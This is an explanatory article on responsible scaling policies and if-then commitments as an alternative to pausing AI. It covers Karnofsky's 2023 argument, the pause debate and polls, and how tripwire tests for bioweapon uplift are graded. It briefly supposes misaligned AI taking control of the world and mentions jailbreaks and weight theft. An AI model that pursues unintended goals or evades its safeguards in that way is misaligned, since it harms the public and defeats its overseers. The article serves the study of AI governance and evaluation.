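# Responsible scaling policies and if-then commitments as an alternative to pausing AI development

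## Background: the people, the policies and the 2023 debate about a pause

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company states which safeguards each model capability requires, and what it will do if those safeguards are not ready. In stricter versions, the company commits to withholding a model or halting work on stronger ones until the safeguards are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 while working at the funder Open Philanthropy, calls such promises "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not.

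The idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) took shape in 2023, when thousands of people were instead calling for an immediate halt to training the largest models. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that the world would pause now if it were all up to him, but that he backed RSPs because a much broader group of people might agree to them.

### Karnofsky, his employers and METR

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and then Open Philanthropy, where he was chief executive and later co-chief executive. Open Philanthropy finds causes and recipients for large donors. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, when it was trying to attract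 more donors. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, according to its announcement of the change (Coefficient Giving, 2025). For most of its history, its people had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to its article *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It has funded AI safety work since 2015 and is among the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction, according to the Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*. When Karnofsky took up RSPs in 2023, he was therefore working at an organisation that many people in the field depended on for money.

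METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, especially abilities that could be dangerous. It started as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation under its present name on 4 December 2023. The RSP framework came from this team. In its founding post, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the team credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and METR's Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky was an early contributor and a persistent advocate, but he did not invent the RSP.

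In 2023 Karnofsky took leave from his post as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and then became its director of AI strategy, according to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. By October 2023 he had spent months trying to get companies to adopt RSPs. On 29 April 2024 he left to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, but kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains that he no longer did much grantmaking, that people were confused about this, and that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity, especially given whom he had married. At Carnegie he wrote the fullest statement of the idea, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

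In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic did not announce the hire, but *Fortune* reported it a month later (Mathews and Goldman 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). A spokesperson confirmed that he was working on the company's RSP and on other planning for highly advanced AI. He later led the rewrite of the RSP that Anthropic released in February 2026 (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

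Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder, and her brother Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Karnofsky disclosed the marriage at the top of his October 2023 post, along with the financial interest he had through her in both Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

When Karnofsky moved to Carnegie, a reader, Adam Scholl, guessed that he might be among the ten people who stood to lose the most money from an AI pause, and asked whether he would do anything about it. Karnofsky replied that his wife was not planning to give up all her equity. He wrote that the decision was hers, that the shares carried voting rights that mattered for Anthropic's governance, and that he could not claim impartiality while married to its president, with or without the shares. He called the conflict of interest significant and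 said it was not going away. He also believed that the measures he argued for would, if anything, lower the value of the equity. That is plausible for a rule that slows everyone down, but less obviously true of a rule that Anthropic already follows and its competitors do not.

### Models, weights, tests and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) used "frontier" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models then in existence. Because the standard rises as models improve, a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now.

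Developers make such a model by training it, which means running a very large computation over a great deal of data. Training produces a set of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but, as Karnofsky points out, someone with the weights may be able to undo that training. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model and cut some of them off, but it can't monitor or cut off someone who has stolen the weights.

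People can make a model more capable after training by fine-tuning it on new data, connecting it to tools such as a search engine, or prompting it better, for instance by having it reason step by step. Karnofsky calls these "post-training enhancements", and they cost little compared with a new training run. They also make it harder to declare a model harmless, because a model that cannot do something dangerous this year may be able to do it next year with better tools. If someone has stolen the weights in the meantime, the developer can no longer respond by withdrawing the model.

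A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's first RSP (2023) describes a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Testers cannot have a model attempt the real act, so they use substitutes. To learn whether a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, they may begin by asking it questions about biology and comparing its answers with those of people working without AI. To learn whether a model could survive and spread without human help, they give it a set of practical tasks and count how many it completes. Anthropic set its warning threshold for this second ability at a 50% success rate. Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" part of the commitment, which such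 tests look for, a tripwire.

Safeguards are the measures in the "then" part of an if-then commitment. Some prevent misuse of a model that the public can reach, by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and responding quickly to "jailbreaks", which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. Others protect the model's weights from theft. A developer needs both kinds, because training a model to refuse is of little use once its weights are stolen, and securing the weights doesn't stop a customer from persuading the model to help with something harmful.

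### From the open letter to Bletchley Park

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter has 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's website.

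The requested pause was narrower than much of the discussion around it suggested. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff said that they did not want to ban AI research in general or take existing products off the market, and that the pause would affect only the few developers able to train very large models. They suspected that these companies would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. A public promise by all of them would relieve that pressure, the staff thought, but the companies made no such promise.

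Anthropic published its RSP, the first from a major AI company, on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months and had written several drafts from scratch. The policy sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level was a set of safeguards tied to a level of capability, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, fell under ASL-2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too unreliable to be useful in practice. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic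 misuse, or that showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic, which described the exercise as "building the airplane while flying it", left ASL-4 for later.

The promise that drew most attention was Anthropic's commitment to pause scaling, or hold back new releases, if its ability to scale outpaced its ability to take the precautions the relevant level required. The company defined scaling as any broad increase in its systems' capability, through more computing power or better algorithms. In announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) said customers would notice no change and compared the arrangement to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. Anthropic has revised the policy many times since, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) runs to version 3.4, of 8 July 2026.

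METR published its post on 26 September, a week after the first version of Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic had taken the framework from METR and thanked it for the idea. METR described an RSP as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and saw them as practice for regulation. It also proposed wording that would let a developer continue in some cases if less careful competitors were pressing ahead.

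Throughout October, people in the AI safety community argued over how RSPs related to a pause. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023), a researcher at Anthropic, welcomed the pause campaign for building public support, but complained that it lacked a coherent policy and offered RSPs as the concrete proposal. Karnofsky wrote his own post because people kept asking him whether he was for or against a pause.

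On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published safety policies on 27 October. Dario Amodei told the delegates that each of Anthropic's safety levels had "an if-then structure", and that RSPs were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that a number of countries and companies agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, and that several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to do such testing. Governments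 were now considering a scheme that a small nonprofit had developed for willing companies, but none had made it binding.

### Four kinds of pause

In these debates, "pause" meant at least four different things, and people who seemed to disagree about pausing were sometimes talking about different ones.

The March letter asked for an unconditional pause, which is a halt to advancing AI that starts immediately, whatever tests of current models show. Its signatories thought the situation was already bad enough to justify one.

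A conditional pause starts only if a stated condition is met, and ends once the required safeguards are in place. Anthropic's September 2023 commitment is the standard example. The company would never have to pause if its safeguards were always ready before its models required them.

A partial pause leaves out some countries, some developers or some routes to progress. Karnofsky gave the example of a temporary ban on large training runs that let researchers keep improving algorithms and manufacturers keep producing chips. When the ban ended, developers might use the improved algorithms and additional chips, and progress could be faster than if nobody had paused.

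In a unilateral pause, one developer stops while its competitors continue. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky imagined Anthropic announcing that it would slow down. He thought its rivals would be delighted because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to hire people who want to work at the frontier.

A single proposal can belong under more than one of these headings, because they describe when the halt begins, how much it covers and who takes part. The pause in the March letter was unconditional but partial, since it applied only to the largest training runs. Anthropic's promise was conditional and made by one company acting alone. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 reply to the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally". Karnofsky said that if everyone shared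 his views, he would choose an unconditional and nearly complete halt, worldwide and backed by regulation, to general improvements in AI capability, to the algorithms behind them and to the production of the chips most useful for large training runs.

On 26 October 2023 METR amended its post because readers worried that people would take it to mean that a conditional pause was as good as an immediate one, even if the immediate one could be global and reliable. The dispute over unilateral pauses lasted longer. In the discussion under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment. Karnofsky answered that in his writing on if-then commitments he had always looked to government policy to bring about pauses, and had generally allowed for escape clauses.

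## Karnofsky's 2023 argument, premise by premise

Karnofsky published *We’re Not Ready* on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. The post is informal and full of stated doubts, but its argument has five premises:

1. If developers build very powerful AI soon, on something like the present path, the chance that misaligned AI ends up running the world is above 10%, and the world is not ready to prevent it.
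2. The best response would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on scaling up models, on making more of the chips that train them and on improving the algorithms. It might last decades.
3. A campaign for that pause might produce a partial pause instead, which could do good or harm.
4. People who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on conditions under which developers should pause.
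5. Good rules are hard to design, so an early attempt that people can revise has value.

Karnofsky concluded that RSPs were a "robustly good compromise" with people who saw the risk differently. This conclusion doesn't depend on the first two premises, which describe what he wanted. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can reject both and still support RSPs as insurance that many people could accept and improve with practice.

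### The risk and the lack of preparation

AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Karnofsky put the probability of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, at between 10% and 90%. The range shows that he thought the risk was far too high to accept but did not know how high it was.

He also saw a more than 10% chance that transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within a few years. He thought protective measures could not be ready by then. Companies might need years to strengthen their information security. Alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, needed breakthroughs that nobody could predict the timing of, and even decades of effort might not be enough.

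Karnofsky had not held this view a few years earlier. But by 2023, researchers could learn a lot by studying existing models, and he found it hard to rule out that a modestly larger model, or a cheap improvement to an existing one, would pose a catastrophic risk.

One commenter compared the fear of AI catastrophe to a prediction that an asteroid would wipe out humanity within 12 months. The commenter wrote that anyone would ask for evidence of the asteroid, such as a telescope reading, whereas forecasts of AI catastrophe piled assumption on assumption. This was a largely fair description of the evidence in 2023, but it is a stronger objection to an immediate pause than to an RSP, because an RSP makes restrictions depend on similar evidence from test results. Karnofsky called the timing very debatable and wrote that he had tried to work on proposals that made sense to people who disagreed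 with him about it.

A much smaller probability than his could also justify stopping. In a comment on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), someone who had helped draft the testing method for Anthropic's policy guessed that there was about a 1 in 1,000 chance that better tools and fine-tuning could overcome the main limitations of 2023's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The commenter wrote that this chance was enough reason for anyone who ran the world not to scale up.

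### The pause he would have chosen

Karnofsky's ideal pause would let developers keep making models better at specific things, such as resisting jailbreaks or running a search engine, though he admitted that nobody could draw the line between allowed and banned work perfectly. Once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, developers would take that step and then pause again. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or moving forward in small steps.

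Such a pause should cover chips and algorithms, because cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms let a developer build the same model with less money and computing power. A government that capped only the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the cap and eventually police ordinary companies and universities.

Including chips makes the pause much more expensive. A commenter argued that a halt of more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, and seriously hurt TSMC, which manufactures them. Voters who liked the idea of pausing AI models might not like the job losses and the fall in the stock market. Another replied that the damage would depend on the details, since the existing companies might keep their lead by developing new chips with built-in monitoring if governments also required them. Neither the commenters nor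 Karnofsky put a figure on the cost, though Karnofsky did say the pause would be hugely challenging to design even with global agreement.

Milder versions of the idea have prominent supporters. In July 2026 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen called for a deal among all the major powers to slow the development of superintelligence, spreading it over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

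### How a campaign for a pause could go wrong

Karnofsky's third premise is that a campaign for a pause might in practice win legislation in only some countries, and many researchers could then move abroad and continue scaling there. Christiano also worried that a pause in the West alone would push development into places with laxer rules.

A temporary ban on large training runs could also lead to a rebound. Suppose the supply of suitable chips and the efficiency of algorithms both double every year. After a two-year ban, developers would have four times the chips and four times the efficiency, so their next training run could be effectively 16 times as large as their last. Without the ban, they would have reached the same point in two fourfold steps, and testers would have had a year to study the intermediate model. The ban would still have allowed two years of preparation, but the sudden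 jump could be dangerous, and countries could race harder afterwards.

One of Christiano's readers objected that this story lacked evidence. The reader wrote that the research group AI Impacts had looked for historical cases in which unused hardware piled up and then caused a jump, and had found none. AI companies' spending on larger models also helps pay for new chips, so a ban would reduce the supply. This is a good reply for chips, but it is weaker for algorithms because researchers can keep improving them with smaller experiments.

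The ban might also end for bad reasons. Developers might find ways of scaling that fell outside its wording, or governments might accept safeguards that looked good but were inadequate. People might also decide that the advocates of the pause had "cried wolf", and fewer would then listen to the next warning. This is hard to avoid, because if a pause prevents a catastrophe, the public sees only that no catastrophe happened.

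Finally, careful developers might drop out. If a law had many loopholes, compliance would be largely voluntary, and the people most worried about AI would obey while others raced ahead. Karnofsky feared that capabilities would then advance even faster relative to protective measures. He thought the same could happen with no regulation, or with poorly targeted rules, such as limits on releasing language models but not on training them.

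He developed this point in a 2025 interview with Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He considered what would happen if everyone in the world who thought AI was extremely dangerous refused to have anything to do with AI companies. He expected progress to slow slightly because there would be less talent, and he would welcome the slowdown in itself, but he thought the overall effect would be bad. He said too many AI companies do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, so he rejected the common view that the companies are stuck in a race they would all like to leave.

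Karnofsky applied these considerations to two imaginary cases. In the first, Congress bans training runs larger than those behind the best existing models, intending the ban to last until scientists have a convincing way to put limits on the risk. The public broadly supports it, though not overwhelmingly. He thought, with very low confidence, that this would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first, other countries had not joined, and chips and algorithms went on improving. In the second, a president imposes the pause by executive order, enforcement is spotty, and the next president, from the other party, is likely to cancel it. He guessed that this would be bad.

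Both imaginary pauses are partial, and both leave room for a rebound. They differ in how long they would last and what they would signal. Karnofsky hoped that an act of Congress would show other countries how serious the threat was, and that better enforcement and international agreement would follow. So his objection was mainly to a pause that wouldn't last. A campaigner could answer that this is a reason to campaign, since public campaigns try to win laws with broad public support. Karnofsky did not deny this. He wrote that at least someone should be trying, and that he did not want people to mistake his own lack of advocacy for opposition.

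Another of Christiano's readers distinguished two reasons for not supporting a pause. Some think a pause would be the best policy but will never happen, and others think governments would carry it out badly and do harm. According to this reader, pause campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object only when people stay silent for the first reason, because a pause becomes less likely if influential people never learn that experts would ideally want one. Karnofsky had both reasons but did not stay silent.

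### Public opinion and moral pressure

Karnofsky doubted that a big coalition would form around the pause he wanted. A commenter replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strictly enforced global pause, and that only people inside the industry found the idea extreme.

Polls from the time show that the public wanted AI to slow down. In August 2023, two months before the post, 72% of American voters told YouGov that they preferred slower development, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), a digest by an advocacy group that favours regulation. Later pollsters asked about a pause directly. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were told that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans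 at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. The survey found 67% in favour, 16% opposed and 17% not sure. That autumn, 64% of 2,000 adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute had organised the open letter of 2023, so it was not a neutral sponsor, but its figure is close to Verasight's.

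Questions about speed get similar answers. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In October 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press, 2026).

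None of these pollsters asked about Karnofsky's ideal, which would stop the production of advanced chips and might last for decades. Respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster they support a temporary pause, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in a September 2026 poll that Americans wanted AI to slow down but not stop. The polls still suggest that Karnofsky underestimated public support for something like the congressional moratorium he thought would probably be good.

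But public opinion did not lead to legislation. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman added that pacing AI did not mean stopping it, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he saw AI as a contest with China, and that Congress was divided. In a Fox News poll described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), however, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

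This history fits both Karnofsky's doubt that a strong pause was achievable and his critics' view that the public was willing but lacked leaders, since people with his influence put their effort elsewhere. The polls are not enough to determine which view is right.

The same commenter suggested a route that needs no legislation. If people came to see work on human-level AI as shameful, they could stigmatise its researchers, funders and suppliers until the industry shut down, perhaps for decades. The commenter called the industry small, with a few thousand people and some tens of billions of dollars, compared with eight billion people and $360 trillion in assets worldwide. Someone else replied that the companies were already too powerful for an informal backlash to slow them much.

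An effort to shame AI developers could build on some existing public hostility. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. But young adults kept using AI even as they grew more negative about it, and a company that can't build in one county can try another. Shame also works best on people who care what others think of them, so it might drive out the careful developers first, one of the outcomes Karnofsky feared from a badly designed law.

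### What people who disagree gain from a condition

Karnofsky described three groups who would not support an immediate pause but who he thought should support RSPs. He did not say explicitly what each group would gain, but it is not hard to infer.

Some people think the risks are far off, far-fetched or ridiculous. They lose little from a conditional commitment, because they expect that no model will ever meet the condition. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger made this point about people who doubt that language models will ever match human intelligence. If they are right, the thresholds will never restrict anyone.

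Others think that the danger is real and close but that researchers will learn to handle it, partly by experimenting on more powerful models. An immediate pause would prevent those experiments. Under an RSP, developers can keep building as long as safety work keeps up, and if those who hold this view are right about how fast that work will progress, developers will seldom have to stop.

A third group thinks the risks are real but fairly small, and cares more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. An RSP lets American companies continue, and the security it requires would make it harder for a rival government to steal their models. But this group has the weakest reason to support stopping once a model crosses a threshold, because stopping would endanger the lead it cares about most.

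In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could take over the world*, Karnofsky said safety standards interested him partly because people could support them whatever AI risk worried them most. People who agree that one discovery would justify a pause can still argue for other conditions, and he did not claim that an agreed list would be complete. He thought the most valuable step was to get people to agree that the world must prepare for a pause at all.

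### Whether the agreement lasts

Hubinger wrote that commitments about future models are easier to obtain because companies and governments are much more willing to give up value they might have later than value they already have. But once a model meets the condition, people who signed because they thought this would never happen find that they agreed to give up value they now have. By then the company has a product to sell, its investors expect revenue, and its competitors may have a similar model.

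Something like this happened at Anthropic. According to GovAI, the company came to think that its original policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. In 2026 Karnofsky himself defended a move away from "hard commitments" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People can disagree about whether a model has met a condition, and the developer usually knows the most about whether it has.

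Christiano told a reader that he didn't know whether the world could manage a long conditional pause, but that it was much more feasible with good safety standards and strong evidence of danger than without them. This comparison is reasonable, and it makes the agreement depend on how clear the evidence is. People may honour the agreement if tests produce a vivid and undisputed warning, but ambiguous results would let those who doubted the risk go on doubting it.

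In early 2025 a reader found the title of Hubinger's post misleading. The reader thought voluntary RSPs were unlikely to make companies pause until they had reached a reasonable level of safety, but that RSPs enforced through international regulation might deserve the name "pauses done right". Hubinger replied that his plan had always required government intervention. The reader agreed that the post stressed regulation, but thought it should have said plainly that voluntary policies would not be enough.

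### A first attempt that people can revise

Karnofsky's fifth premise comes from his general approach to hard design problems. He wrote that his first instinct is to hope someone will try a design, find its flaws and try again. Companies could start at once, whereas regulation might take a very long time.

Hubinger also thought that early political successes make later ones easier, and cited research showing that American presidents gain influence, rather than use it up, when Congress passes their bills. He thought that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies follow a standard and 20% push ahead without it, because the remedy is obvious. By the start of 2025, however, the reader who criticised his title saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies in the time available.

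A company that can improve its own rules can also weaken them, as Christiano noticed in Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic could change the policy by publishing the new text and getting its board's approval. He considered this much better than nothing because the decision would at least be deliberate, but he wanted effective independent oversight. He also called Anthropic's tests extremely rough, though he thought the chance that their threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe was well over 90%. He thought publishing the rules gave outsiders something specific to debate and a basis for demanding more. How much this helps depends on whether outsiders have any power over the next version.

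### Allies and conflicts of interest

Christiano, Hubinger and Karnofsky all supported RSPs in 2023, but they had different views on pausing. Christiano agreed with Karnofsky that a lasting global pause covering hardware would reduce the risk further. But Christiano considered such a pause politically and practically difficult and very costly, and did not want it to be the only option. He also proposed a middle option, in which governments would limit how fast the computing power behind the largest models grows. This would give society more time to adapt and reduce the risk of surprises.

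Hubinger was less patient with the pause campaign. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should therefore campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. Anyone without such a condition, he argued, wants a permanent stop, which he did not think was realistic yet. Even for a permanent stop, he thought the best route would be an RSP with thresholds that no company could meet. His argument understates the difference between a pause and an RSP. An unconditional pause stops work until someone shows that it is safe to continue, while a typical RSP lets work continue until a test finds something dangerous, which a poor test may miss.

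A later pause has advantages that Karnofsky mostly left for the optimists in his second group to argue. Safety researchers would have more powerful models to study during the pause, and the models' abilities might by then have persuaded more people that a pause was necessary. The drawback is the chance of stopping too late.

None of the three was disinterested. Hubinger had helped draft Anthropic's RSP, Christiano was promoting an idea he had helped design, and Karnofsky had ties through his marriage and his financial interest. One commenter wrote that the first half of Karnofsky's post was very close to their own views, but wondered how much those ties explained his preference for RSPs over an immediate pause.

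Nobody can answer that from outside, and perhaps Karnofsky couldn't either. The conflict of interest matters more for some premises than for others. Readers can check whether his three groups have reason to accept a conditional commitment. They have to rely much more on his judgement on the harms of a partial pause and on how few people agree with him, and he offered little evidence on either. Those are also the premises that count against a policy that would have badly hurt Anthropic.

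### Whether a little more safety helps

The argument assumes that each improvement in testing, security or alignment lowers the risk from AI a little, so even an imperfect policy at a few companies is worth having. Karnofsky calls the hopeful version of this view "success without dignity", meaning that people handle AI badly and things turn out well anyway. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2025 he rated humanity's handling of AI at close to zero out of ten but still put the odds of a good outcome at roughly even.

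In his hopeful story, the first AI systems with roughly human abilities may be somewhat misaligned without all seeking power, and fairly simple measures could be enough to get useful work out of them. Developers would then put these systems to work on safety. Because a company can run many copies at once, even a few months could yield millions of person-years of research before much more powerful systems arrived. Not every company would have to be careful, because the AI systems of responsible companies could help detect and resist dangerous ones.

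Christiano made the bolder claim that very good RSPs could cut the risk tenfold, though he was assuming international regulation rather than voluntary policies alone. A reader found this wild, arguing that the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, and that the effort required probably lies outside the range people would make in anything like normal circumstances.

In a simple model of the disagreement, alignment requires an unknown amount of effort, D, and people make an effort, E. They fail if D is greater than E, so the risk is P(D > E). Multiplying their effort by 1,000 lowers the risk by the probability that D lies between E and 1,000E. Christiano thought a high effort was about 1,000 times a low one, and that a pause of many years with that much extra work would cut the risk substantially. The reader first put the benefit of the extra work at about five percentage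 points, then on reflection raised it to perhaps 20. By the end of the exchange, the reader still expected strong regulation to reduce the risk by a factor of only about 1.25. In March 2026, the reader also withdrew an earlier forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk from about 60% to about 50%.

Yudkowsky rejects the outlook more thoroughly. He expects superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and has called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In the model's terms, he thinks D is far beyond anything a company could achieve while continuing to scale, and that better tests and safeguards therefore barely change the result. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, he wrote that he had never trusted it at all, a remark that appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

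If he is right, the ability of RSPs to attract a broad coalition matters little, because the coalition would be agreeing to something that does not work. In Karnofsky's view, holding out for a complete halt means giving up smaller improvements that could prevent a catastrophe. But Karnofsky never argued that these improvements could make AI safe by themselves. In the 2025 interview he said that he saw no way to reach a truly low level of risk without government policy playing an important role, because high assurance would require an end to the race and the same rules for everyone.

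## How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky's September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment explains if-then commitments through one example, an AI model that can advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. He wrote the commitment himself instead of copying it from a company's policy, because commercial and legal aims can affect how a company presents its commitments.

His acknowledgments credit the name "if-then commitments" to another paper, probably the one on managing AI risks that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in October 2023. A common name was useful because Anthropic had its RSP, OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework. The name also fits a rule that a regulator imposes on companies.

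### The tripwire

Few people know how to make a weapon of mass destruction, and very few of them want to. Karnofsky worried that a future model could take the place of an expert adviser for anyone who could use it, answering a novice's questions throughout the work.

In his example, a model reaches the tripwire when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His footnotes describe someone who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise or experience, and they give more than 10% as an example of a substantial chance. He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but cited an estimate of 7–13 million excess deaths from Covid-19 for comparison.

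A 10% chance of success applies to each attempt, so if ten people made independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 65%.

Small differences in wording affect when a model crosses a tripwire. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a similar threshold, but it assumed a person with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course. That person needs slightly less help than Karnofsky's novice, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold a little earlier.

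The danger also depends on things outside the model. Karnofsky noted that if governments and suppliers restricted access to key materials and technologies enough, even someone with expert advice might be unable to make a weapon. A tripwire is therefore only a rough guide to risk, and the right place to set it can change even if AI capabilities don't.

### Four grades of evaluation

The ideal test would be a controlled experiment. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise and tell them to make and release a particular weapon. Everyone would have basic equipment, textbooks and search engines, but only some would have the AI model. The researchers would measure how often the people with the model succeeded and whether they did better than those without it. Nobody can run this experiment, mainly because it would mean releasing real weapons.

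Even without that problem, the trial would be expensive. The following arithmetic is not in Karnofsky's paper. If each participant had a 10% chance of success, a trial with 20 participants would still produce no successes about 12% of the time. Researchers would need 29 participants to bring that chance below 5%. At $50,000 each, they would cost almost $1.5 million, not counting the control group.

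A more practical experiment uses a harmless substitute for the weapon. Participants do laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the real work but take less time. Such trials are still slow and costly, and in 2024 they were not the main way developers tested models.

Researchers can also have a human expert stand in for a future AI model. Some participants can message the expert, while the control group cannot. The experiment shows where novices get stuck and when advice helps most, though it doesn't directly test any existing model. Researchers can then ask a model questions from the transcripts and compare its answers with the expert's. The experiment also tests the theory behind the tripwire. If novices usually fail even with an expert's help, an AI model that merely matches the expert may be less dangerous than Karnofsky feared.

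The simplest tests, which were also the most common in 2024, are questions about chemistry or biology. A model that does worse on them than people who have search engines but no advanced AI is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser. A high score is much harder to interpret, because answering questions is far easier than guiding someone through months of practical work.

Easy tests can therefore show that a weak model is safe, but they stop being informative once models improve enough to pass them, because passing an easy test doesn't show that a model is dangerous. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, December 2024) proposed preparing "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year. In the novice example, a model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making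 the weapon.

A model that passed a limit eval might still be unable to cause a catastrophe outside the laboratory. But no further practical test could settle the matter, so Karnofsky thought developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model had the tripwire capability, and act accordingly. Limit evals also help people design tests that are easier to run. If passing the limit eval requires being able to do a certain task, failing at that task is evidence that a model lacks the tripwire capability.

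### Getting a model's best performance

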